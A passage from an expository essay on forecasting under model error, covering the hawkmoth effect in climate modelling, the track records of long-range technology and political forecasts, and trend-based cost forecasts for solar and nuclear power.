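| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

By week eight he forecasts a pond less than half full when it is nearly at capacity.

Frigg and colleagues also let the Freshman run an ensemble, as weather forecasters do. They gave him 1,024 slightly different starting densities and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal ranges. They then ran the same starting densities through the true equation. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but not at all after eight. At eight weeks, the probabilities from the true equation still covered the real density, while the Freshman confidently predicted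 other outcomes and gave the real one almost no chance.

In repeats of the experiment from 2,048 random starting points, the Freshman's eight-week probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as misleading as in the original example, so an unlucky starting point doesn't explain that result.

Frigg and colleagues then had the Freshman open a casino that took bets on the density four weeks ahead, a lead time at which his probabilities still looked good. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. One always bet a tenth of her money on outcomes that the Freshman rated more than 50% likely, another on outcomes between 25% and 50%, and so on down to the least likely. None of them had any information that he lacked. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money. In 2,048 further trials in which the casino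 began with £1 million, it usually went bust within a few rounds and never lasted more than about 40.

Most of the losses came from outcomes the Freshman had called very unlikely, because he had promised large payouts on them. Frigg and colleagues suggest setting a floor, or minimum, for the probabilities. With a floor of 20%, an event the model gives a 5% chance counts as 20%, while its opposite stays at 95%. The two add up to more than 100%, so they are no longer probabilities, but they limit the damage from a wrong model. Two gamblers still beat the casino when the floor was 5%, one when it was 10%, and none when it was 20%. Frigg and colleagues could find a safe floor for the pond by trial because they knew the true equation. A real forecaster would have to estimate the floor from a record of past misses.

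Another remedy would be to give each possible model a probability and average their forecasts. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can list every possible model, and that the ones a forecaster has thought of may all be wrong. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer, in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, reply that modern statistics has many tools for handling uncertainty about models, but concede the problem is serious for climate science.

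### How much of the fish example carries over to climate

Philosophers call this sensitivity to a model's equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. To argue that the effect isn't limited to their fish example, Frigg and colleagues use the mathematics of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if small enough changes to its equations leave its overall pattern of behavior intact. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that some unstable systems have no stable system arbitrarily close to them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model, in which effects aren't simply proportional to causes, should first show that the model is structurally stable. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that instability makes probabilities diverge as they do in the pond example.

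Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, also points out that whole classes of climate models could still be stable, even though Smale's theorem shows that stability isn't the general rule among all possible systems. Finding out whether they are stable is extremely hard for models this complex.

The most detailed reply comes from Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. They accept that model error sometimes ruins a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, and ask how common this is. Their main point is that structural instability isn't a kind of chaos. A system is structurally unstable if some equation very close to its own produces a different pattern of behavior, but most nearby equations may not do so, and forecasts may not go wrong quickly.

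They also dispute that the two fish equations are really close, and simple arithmetic supports them. Small differences in the logistic map double about once a week on average, so an error of 0.005 grows to 0.64 in seven weeks. An error of 0.005 in the starting density would have ruined the forecast about as fast. NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability* reports that small changes to the same equation and to its starting value limit predictability in similar ways. On this view, the Freshman's equation adds a new small error every week, and the system's chaos amplifies it.

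With perfect equations, better measurements keep extending the fish forecast, but if the equation is even slightly wrong, they can't extend it past a certain limit. The Freshman could have widened his ensemble by adding a random error of up to 0.005 every week, but he would have needed to know roughly how wrong his equation was.

Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the argument as an analogy and ask where climate models differ from the pond. An important difference is that climate projections are mostly about long-run averages. Over many weeks, the fish density averages 0.500 under the Freshman's equation and about 0.498 under the true one, so the structural error that makes his week-eight forecast useless changes the long-run average by about half a percent. Frigg and colleagues similarly found that by weeks 16 and 32 the two sets of probabilities looked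 alike again, because both had spread out into the pond's normal range.

They warn that this recovery may be specific to the fish equations, and that the real climate has no fixed normal range to return to because its outside inputs keep changing. Frigg and Smith's 2022 reply, *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, rejects the criticisms and restates the claim as a conditional: if a model is structurally unstable, then structural error limits the probabilities it can give.

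However, most projections of global average temperature from the 1970s and 1980s were close to the warming of the next 20 to 40 years. The models behind them had far larger structural errors than the Freshman's. Some had no oceans that absorb heat, and most treated clouds only roughly. But global temperature depends on an energy budget that constrains every reasonable model, and errors in that budget don't double every week.

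The hawkmoth argument is much stronger for local detail. In 2009 the British government project UKCP09 published probabilities for local weather decades ahead. Frigg and colleagues give the example of the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. That temperature depends on where high-pressure systems settle and how dry the soil is, and the global energy budget does little to determine either. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg also concede that fine-grained regional projections are more vulnerable. *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation*, a working paper from a British climate economics center, argues that existing methods understate the uncertainty in regional predictions because they explore too little of the possible model error.

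### Models that ran too hot and regional changes they missed

Climate models have become more detailed but still have structural errors. Researchers compare models by their climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which is 3.7/λ in the simple energy budget. Sensitivity ranged from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C in the generation of models available for the IPCC's 2021 report, a wider range than in the previous generation. Much of the increase at the top of the range came from how the models approximate clouds. Many of the most sensitive models also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers recorded.

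The IPCC's scientists therefore combined the models with observed warming, evidence from ancient climates and separate studies of clouds, whereas earlier reports had largely used the models' average as their forecast. They gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, where "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and other climate scientists warned that researchers who simply averaged all the new models would overstate future warming.

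This problem was fixable because global temperature could be checked against a long record and a simple energy budget. Regional records are shorter, and regional energy budgets are less simple. *The Other Climate Crisis* (Shaw and Stevens, 2025) argues that climate science has projected global warming successfully, but that mismatches between models and observations are accumulating at the regional scale. In the tropical Pacific, for example, most models simulate more warming in the east than in the west, but since about 1980 the east has warmed little or even cooled. Over dry regions, the models simulate an increase in the air's moisture, but weather stations have mostly not recorded one.

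The Pacific's pattern of warm and cool water shifts rainfall and drought on several continents. A model that gets this pattern wrong can project global temperature correctly and still produce the wrong outlook for farmers in Peru or California.

Researchers still disagree about why the models missed the Pacific pattern. The mismatch may come from a structural error that nearly all the models share, or partly from a natural swing that will reverse. Modelers can run a simulation many times to see how large such swings get, but they have only one observed history to compare the results with.

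## Expert predictions of technology since the 1960s

Most long-range technology forecasts are published without the model behind them. An expert might predict that a machine will exist by the year 2000 without explaining how she arrived at that date. If the forecast fails, no one can search the model for the cause, as climate modelers can search their equations. Researchers who study these forecasts mostly count how many came true, and their estimates of the share that did range from less than 10% to more than 75%.

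### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of experts judge how many of them had occurred.

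Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes Albright's method. Eight judges graded each forecast as 1 ("bingo"), 2 ("okay"), 3 ("not yet"), 4 ("oops") or 5 ("what?"), and Albright counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed. The rule was fairly strict, since a forecast graded "okay" by seven judges and "not yet" by one would fail with an average of 2.125.

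Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later graded the same list. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. The same forecasts can therefore score 45%, 49% or 74%, depending on who grades them and whether near misses count.

The judges gave their best grades to cheap high-capacity communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. They gave their worst grades to human hibernation (listed twice, for short and long periods), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive missile defense.

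These forecasts failed for different reasons. By 2000 nobody knew how to make a person hibernate. Nuclear excavation was possible, since the United States had dug a huge crater with a nuclear explosion in 1962, but fallout and public opposition stopped it. A forecaster who considers only what engineers can build leaves out whether people will accept it. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) gives a milder example from the Hudson Institute's forecasts, in which automated grocery stores were feasible but people didn't want them.

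Kahn and Wiener didn't give a probability for each item. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, but elsewhere that the book wasn't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks they did expect 90% to 95% of the list to come true. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Items on the first list were supposed to be more likely than these, so they must have had a chance above 83%.

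If the forecasters gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 happened, their Brier score was 0.45, where lower is better. Giving every innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Even if they meant only 75%, their score was 0.34, so they were overconfident on any plausible reading.

### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted the list into nine fields, including health, materials, aerospace and defense. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or less in every other field.

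He attributes the difference to a steady trend. Computing and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, and continued to for the rest of the century. Cheaper equipment also lowered the cost of inventing the next generation and let more people contribute, which kept the trend going. An expert needed only a simple model, in which whatever was expensive and rare in 1967 would become cheap and common.

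The wording of the forecasts probably helped too. Each one gave a deadline, so it failed only if progress was slower than expected. Kay writes that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and drugs. Electronics was the only large field in which they would have expected too little. Kahn and Wiener could therefore underestimate progress in computing and still have their forecasts counted as correct.

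Two other groups found a similar pattern. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) gave forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems an average accuracy score of 87%, compared with 65% for forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armor. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data.

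A trend can still mislead someone who doesn't know what drives it or what people will do with the result. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed well-known futurists' predictions in 2022, gives several examples. In 1998 Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He expected mobile phones to spread but didn't foresee that they would make extra lines pointless. In 1970 Alvin Toffler listed the top speeds of human travel, from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to imagine the curve continuing. More than 50 years later, airline passengers travel no faster than they did then.

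### Why the scores disagree

Fye and colleagues studied about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. Mullins, one of the colleagues, later extended the work in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to forecasts at least ten years ahead, including some about population, energy and the economy. Both studies counted a forecast as successful if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date.

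Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a third project, which he commissioned from the firm Arb Research. The firm collected predictions from about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction, so nobody could say he had picked writers known for being right. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of notable futurists for a similar reason.

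| Scored by | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 by Kahn and Wiener | 33 | Average grade of "okay" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts from many sources | 11 or more | Happened within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20 to 30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
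| Karnofsky | 458 by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 30 or more | Clearly right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | 44%, 47% and 32% |
| Luu | 59 by Ray Kurzweil | Varies | True as written | 7% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from how early arrivals are scored. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that armed drones would exist in 2020. Under the 30% rule, they had to appear between 2011 and 2029, so the forecast would fail if they appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count it as a success, because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020.

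They were also generous in dropping statements too vague to judge and in rewriting hedged forecasts. "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available", so a forecaster who had committed to very little could get full credit. But partial credit made little difference, since counting only forecasts that the experts rated more than half right gives 73% instead of 76%. The score rises to 89% if a forecast counts as correct whenever it named a promising direction for research.

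The choice of subject probably mattered too. Kott and Perconti note that a major weapons program often takes about two decades from concept to first use. Some of the forecasters, who included defense analysts and army officers, may have been predicting that existing projects would finish.

Karnofsky's percentages leave out 69 predictions that Arb rated as ambiguous or near misses. Counting all of these as wrong lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Luu argues that near misses should count as wrong. He also found that Arb had rated some statements "unambiguously right" although they said only that something "may well" happen, a claim that can't be wrong.

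Graders have disagreed widely about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. He has claimed that 86% of them were right, counting as correct 12 that were off by a year or two. Luu graded a list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited as evidence for that figure, and found four out of 59 correct. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong rated 105 predictions for 2019 that Kurzweil made in 1999. Karnofsky reports that ratings of "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered ratings of "true" or "weakly true" by almost three to one. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

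Strict grading doesn't fully explain the low scores Luu gave the futurists. By the same standard, he gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew his field in detail, while most of the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. But Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, which weakens the comparison, and shorter forecasts may be easier.

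A hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against people who made extreme claims. Arb therefore rated each prediction's difficulty. Asimov got 10 of his 21 hard predictions right, but Heinlein got only one of 17. These ratings are rough, since the raters were judging decades later how surprising each prediction had once seemed.

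Karnofsky concludes that past forecasters often got 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and that their mistake was to sound too sure. This description fits Kahn and Wiener, but it is harder to test for most of the others because they rarely said how sure they were.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019) studied old forecasts to find out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, but could learn little from them.

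Many of these predictions are too vague to grade. In 1964 experts predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be or how many days ahead. Others predicted "wide access" to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

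Judging even a precise forecast requires a rule for how close is close enough. A 1980 report predicted that the world's population would grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. It grew by about 50%, to a little over 6.1 billion. Sometimes the data no longer match what was forecast. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over, but one of the two available sources counted only people aged 15 and over.

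Forecasts without probabilities are a bigger problem, because nobody can check the forecaster's calibration. Words like "likely" don't help much, since people use them to mean very different probabilities.

Muehlhauser also wanted a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight line through past data. Without one, nobody can tell whether Kahn and Wiener's 45% was better than an ordinary engineer would have done. Mullins did compare the forecasts she studied with uninformed guesses and found that the forecasts did better at every horizon, but Muehlhauser didn't find the comparison convincing. He advises against drawing major conclusions from her study, even though he commissioned it. She could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, and she treated them all as predictions of when something would first happen.

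Few of the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since in many cases nobody planned to check their predictions. Hit rates also leave out inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a more serious limitation of their study than the judges' subjectivity, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not foresee.

Whether long-range forecasting is feasible depends on the question. The sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody can do better than 50% on a coin tossed ten years from now. An average hit rate therefore depends heavily on which questions people chose to ask. It is more useful to find out which kinds of question are predictable, as Albright did by comparing fields.

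By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, many with probabilities, and had scored 743 of them. Accuracy had no clear relationship with how far ahead the staff were predicting. This result calls for caution, because the staff chose what to predict and may have made long-range forecasts mainly about things that change slowly.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by planning the scoring in advance. From the 1980s he asked experts for probabilities on precise questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country would deploy a nuclear weapon within 25 years. He could then compare their forecasts with random guesses.

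People often cite Tetlock's 2005 book as evidence that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy fell toward chance less than he had expected, and that none of the 25-year forecasts had reached their target dates.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions covered which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, both of which rarely change. For each topic, they compared specialists with generalists.

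The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. A plausible reason is that a nuclear weapons program takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, which specialists know about. Borders often change after a sudden political collapse, and knowing a region well may not help predict when that will happen.

The result depends on a small number of events. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for imaginary histories, the specialists' advantage grew if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 but disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Border changes also come in groups. The breakup of the Soviet Union alone created more than a dozen new countries.

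### Popper's argument against predicting discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that scientifically predicting the future course of history is impossible in principle. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because anyone who did would already have made the discovery. He accepted other predictions about society, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

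His argument holds for the content of a discovery. Someone who had described the theory of relativity in full in 1890 would have been its discoverer. But many technology forecasts can be made without knowing that content. Kahn and Wiener's best-graded forecast was for cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". They described what the technology would do and left open how it would work. They didn't need to know how to make the glass for light pipes, now called optical fibers, which carry most of the world's long-distance data.

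The physicist Michio Kaku made more specific predictions and was less accurate. In 1997 he predicted that microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020 and that computers would need to switch to light, molecules or DNA to keep improving. Luu graded part of Kaku's book and gave it a score of 3%.

Popper's argument also doesn't rule out measuring how fast a technology has improved and assuming that it will keep improving at that rate, as in statistical forecasts of costs. Fye and colleagues found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when, and neither kind of prediction requires knowing the discovery in advance.

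Unknown discoveries still matter, because a trend may depend on them. A forecaster who can't describe the next discovery usually can't be sure that there is one to make, or how long it will take. Human hibernation was a clear goal, but reaching it required biological knowledge that nobody had.

A forecast is more likely to come true when there are several ways to reach the goal. The physicist Gerard O'Neill argued that people could have predicted the car before anyone invented the internal combustion engine, because steam could also have powered it. Yet in 1981 he predicted that there would be many space colonies by about 2010, with more under construction every year. Rockets could already reach orbit, but his forecast also depended on launches becoming far cheaper and many people wanting to live in space.

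## Cost forecasts for solar power and other technologies

The computing forecasts of 1967 did well because a steady trend continued. Some forecasters rely on trends alone. They fit a curve to a technology's past costs and extend it, without describing the inventions, factories or policies that make the technology cheaper. For solar power, this method has predicted costs more accurately than far more detailed models.

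### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name Moore's law more broadly, for any cost that falls by the same percentage every year:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−rt)

C(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit after t years, and r is the rate of decline. If r is 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

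In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes, proposed that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, a percentage economists call the learning rate.

If solar panels follow Moore's law, they get cheaper over time whatever governments do, so a government may as well wait to buy them. If they follow Wright's law, buying panels today makes later ones cheaper, or at least accompanies the research and effort that lower their cost.

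The two laws are hard to distinguish using past data. The researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with r = wg. With a 20% learning rate and cumulative production growing by 40% a year, both laws have the cost falling by about 10% a year. They diverge only when growth changes. If cumulative production growth drops to 10%, the decline slows to about 3% a year under Wright's law but stays at 10% under Moore's law.

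### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology, fitted the laws to the early years and forecast the later ones. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. But Wright's law had an advantage, because the tests used actual production figures for the later years, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

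Another of the laws, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They took this mismatch as a sign of overfitting.

Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) also found that when one law is far off for a technology, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging the two forecasts would therefore remove little of the error.

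### How far off a trend forecast should be

A forecaster also needs to know how far the real cost may stray from the curve. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for a random walk with drift, a simple model in which the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. Their effects are permanent, so if a silicon shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher level.

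The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it for τ (tau) years. A new shock with variance K² occurs in each of those years. The variances of independent shocks add, so the shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of the forecast.

The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, since each of the m past changes contained a shock. The variance of their average is K²/m. The forecast repeats this error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is:

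variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is chance and the second is parameter error. There is no term for structural error.

Suppose K is 0.15, about the value for solar modules (the panels without their wiring and mounts), and m is 20. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or 0.34. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.58, so the forecast is typically off by a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 20), or 0.90, and the factor is about 2.6. At that point, the error in the drift contributes as much to the variance as all the new shocks combined.

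### How the intervals did in hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then moved the starting point forward by a year and repeated the process, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts.

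The likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next, the predicted errors matched the real ones well, but they had chosen 63% because it gave the best match. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost records, the average was only about 25%, which left the intervals too narrow. Some of the extra width may therefore make up for something else the model lacks, such as trends that speed up or slow down.

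The correction makes a large difference. Suppose a solar module costs $1.00 per watt, its cost has been falling by about 10% a year, and K and m are as before:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 80% interval, simple formula | 80% interval, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.61 | $0.38 to $0.98 | $0.32 to $1.14 |
| 10 | $0.37 | $0.17 to $0.77 | $0.14 to $1.00 |
| 20 | $0.14 | $0.04 to $0.46 | $0.03 to $0.70 |

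With the correction, the ten-year interval extends up to today's price, even though the cost has been falling for 20 years. Farmer and Lafond's own forecast for solar modules used 33 years of data and gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013.

For forecasts made more than 11 years ahead, there were signs that costs fell more slowly than the method predicted, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

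### Experts against trend lines

Expert forecasts of energy costs have mostly done worse than these simple methods. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests surveys of experts against four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. It uses forecasts of 2019 costs for nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyzer, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen.

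Each forecast included a 90% interval. The trend models' intervals contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. When Meng and colleagues produced forecasts for 2030, the experts' intervals were again generally narrower than the trend models'.

But the trend models were wrong too, with central forecasts above the real costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. In onshore wind, for example, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate over about five years was two to four times the long-term rate. Most of the experts the lab surveyed in 2015 didn't expect this, and a trend line wouldn't have predicted it either.

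The comparison is small, and no forecast looked more than ten years ahead. The same policies affected several of the technologies, so five misses in the same direction may largely reflect one cause. Diaz Anadon, the senior researcher, also notes in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the technologies are correlated and that the comparison covers a particular period.

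Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for forecasting its costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project needs customizing. Researchers then use data on older technologies to convert the ratings into a range of learning rates. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the real costs by 83% to 100%.

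### Why official projections put solar too low

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* is a widely used set of energy projections. Its 2012 edition included the 450 scenario, designed to keep global warming below 2°C, in which the world's solar power reached 2,200 terawatt-hours a year by 2035. Solar generated 2,100 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Resources for the Future, an American research institute. It passed the scenario's 2035 level ten years early, in 2025, when it generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

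The scenario projected what would happen under climate policies strong enough to cut coal use by about 2% a year. Coal use rose to a record instead, yet solar still grew faster than projected. Weak climate policy can't explain that error, but another wrong input could, since support for solar in particular may have been stronger than the IEA assumed. The IEA's ambitious scenarios were much more accurate for wind power.

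Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, energy researchers at LUT University in Finland, reviewed every *World Energy Outlook* published from 1993 to 2022. The projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but most projections of solar power were far too low, as in the 2012 scenario.

The large academic models that inform climate policy also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. These integrated assessment models simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modeling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and the highest was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that rate cuts the cost by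 about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

Most of these models already included Wright's law. Way and colleagues think an important reason for the error was that modelers had added limits to the law. One was a floor cost, below which the modeled cost of solar could never fall. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below the published floors. Another was a cap on how quickly the world could install solar panels.

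Modelers added these limits because a model without them may project solar panels being installed faster than anyone could build them. Many of these models calculate the cheapest energy mix as if the future were fully known, and under Wright's law, installing more solar makes it cheaper, which makes it worth installing still more. But nobody knew where the limits should be, and every limit that was too tight pushed the forecast toward too little solar.

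A cap on installation also keeps the cost high. With a 20% learning rate, five doublings of cumulative production bring the cost down to 33% of its starting level. If the cap allows only two doublings, the cost stops at 64%, and solar then looks too expensive to justify a higher cap. A floor cost is a structural error in the strict sense, because no learning rate can bring the cost below the floor.

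Lopez, Keiner and Breyer emphasize other omissions in the IEA's model. It appears to include only large batteries connected to the grid, leaving out those in homes and electric cars, and its scenarios make little use of fuels produced with electricity. Solar is worth less in the model because there are fewer ways to store or use midday power. All three advocate a fully renewable energy system, and they haven't shown how much of the error these omissions explain.

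### Where solar forecasts stand now

Way and colleagues dropped the floors and caps and combined Wright's law with error estimates like Farmer and Lafond's. Their forecasts depend on how much the world installs. If the world moves away from fossil fuels by about 2050, they estimate a 95% chance that solar electricity will cost between roughly $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour that year. They also estimate about an 80% chance that this fast transition would cost less overall than keeping today's energy system, even without counting climate damage. That estimate covers far more than solar panels and depends on assumptions supported by less data, such as constant unit costs for power grids.

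Forecasters can also apply Wright's law in several ways. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolyzers, found that different reasonable assumptions about who learns from whom give materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. Suppose Europe has built 1 gigawatt of electrolyzers and the whole world has built 15, including Europe's. If European builders learn only from their own projects, one more European gigawatt doubles their experience and cuts their costs by 20%. If everyone learns from everyone, the same gigawatt cuts their costs by only about 2%.

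In October 2025, the IEA predicted that the world would add nearly 600 gigawatts of solar capacity that year. The world added 605, so this short-term forecast was good. pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected additions to dip slightly from 2026 to 2028 and approach 700 gigawatts in 2030, citing policy changes in China and the United States. The two scenarios in its 2025 *World Energy Outlook* average 540 and 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The IEA therefore still projects roughly flat annual additions.

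Lopez, Keiner and Breyer instead expect annual additions to reach 1,000 gigawatts by 2030 and perhaps 3,000 during the 2030s. Resources for the Future also suspects that many current projections are too low. Wind and solar generation together grew by more than 18% a year from 2014 to 2024, but the most optimistic scenario it compares projects growth of only 9% a year to 2050.

The IEA's past projections were far too low, but that doesn't prove it is wrong this time. Exponential growth in installations has to slow eventually, and forecasts that extend the trend can also miss badly. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That will turn out far too high, since solar supplied a little over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, and electricity is only part of energy use.

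### Nuclear power and the limits of cost trends

Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the 1950s, when the first commercial nuclear plant opened (1956) and a satellite carried solar cells into orbit (1958). By 2013, solar modules cost about 1/2,330 of their 1956 price, while electricity from new American nuclear plants had become two to three times as expensive. In the 1950s neither technology had a cost record, so no trend model could have predicted which one would become cheap. Expert forecasts also underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades, according to a review cited by Farmer and Lafond.

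Factories mass-produce solar panels, while each nuclear plant is a huge, complex construction project. Stricter safety requirements have also made nuclear plants more expensive. A curve fitted to past costs contains none of this information. It can show that nuclear costs are rising only after they have risen for some years.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs weren't clearly falling, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn, which left 53 for their hindcasts. They chose these using each technology's full cost record, which a forecaster working partway through it wouldn't have had. The data also overrepresent technologies that survived, since a product that companies abandon after three years rarely leaves a long cost record. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The intervals therefore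 apply to a technology already known to be improving, and a forecaster looking at a new one has to allow for the chance that it never improves.

A trend model can't predict the end of its own trend, as in the example of 1,000-fold growth. The cost of building coal plants fell for much of the 20th century and began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond's data include several such breaks, so their corrected intervals allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency, but they don't show when one will come.

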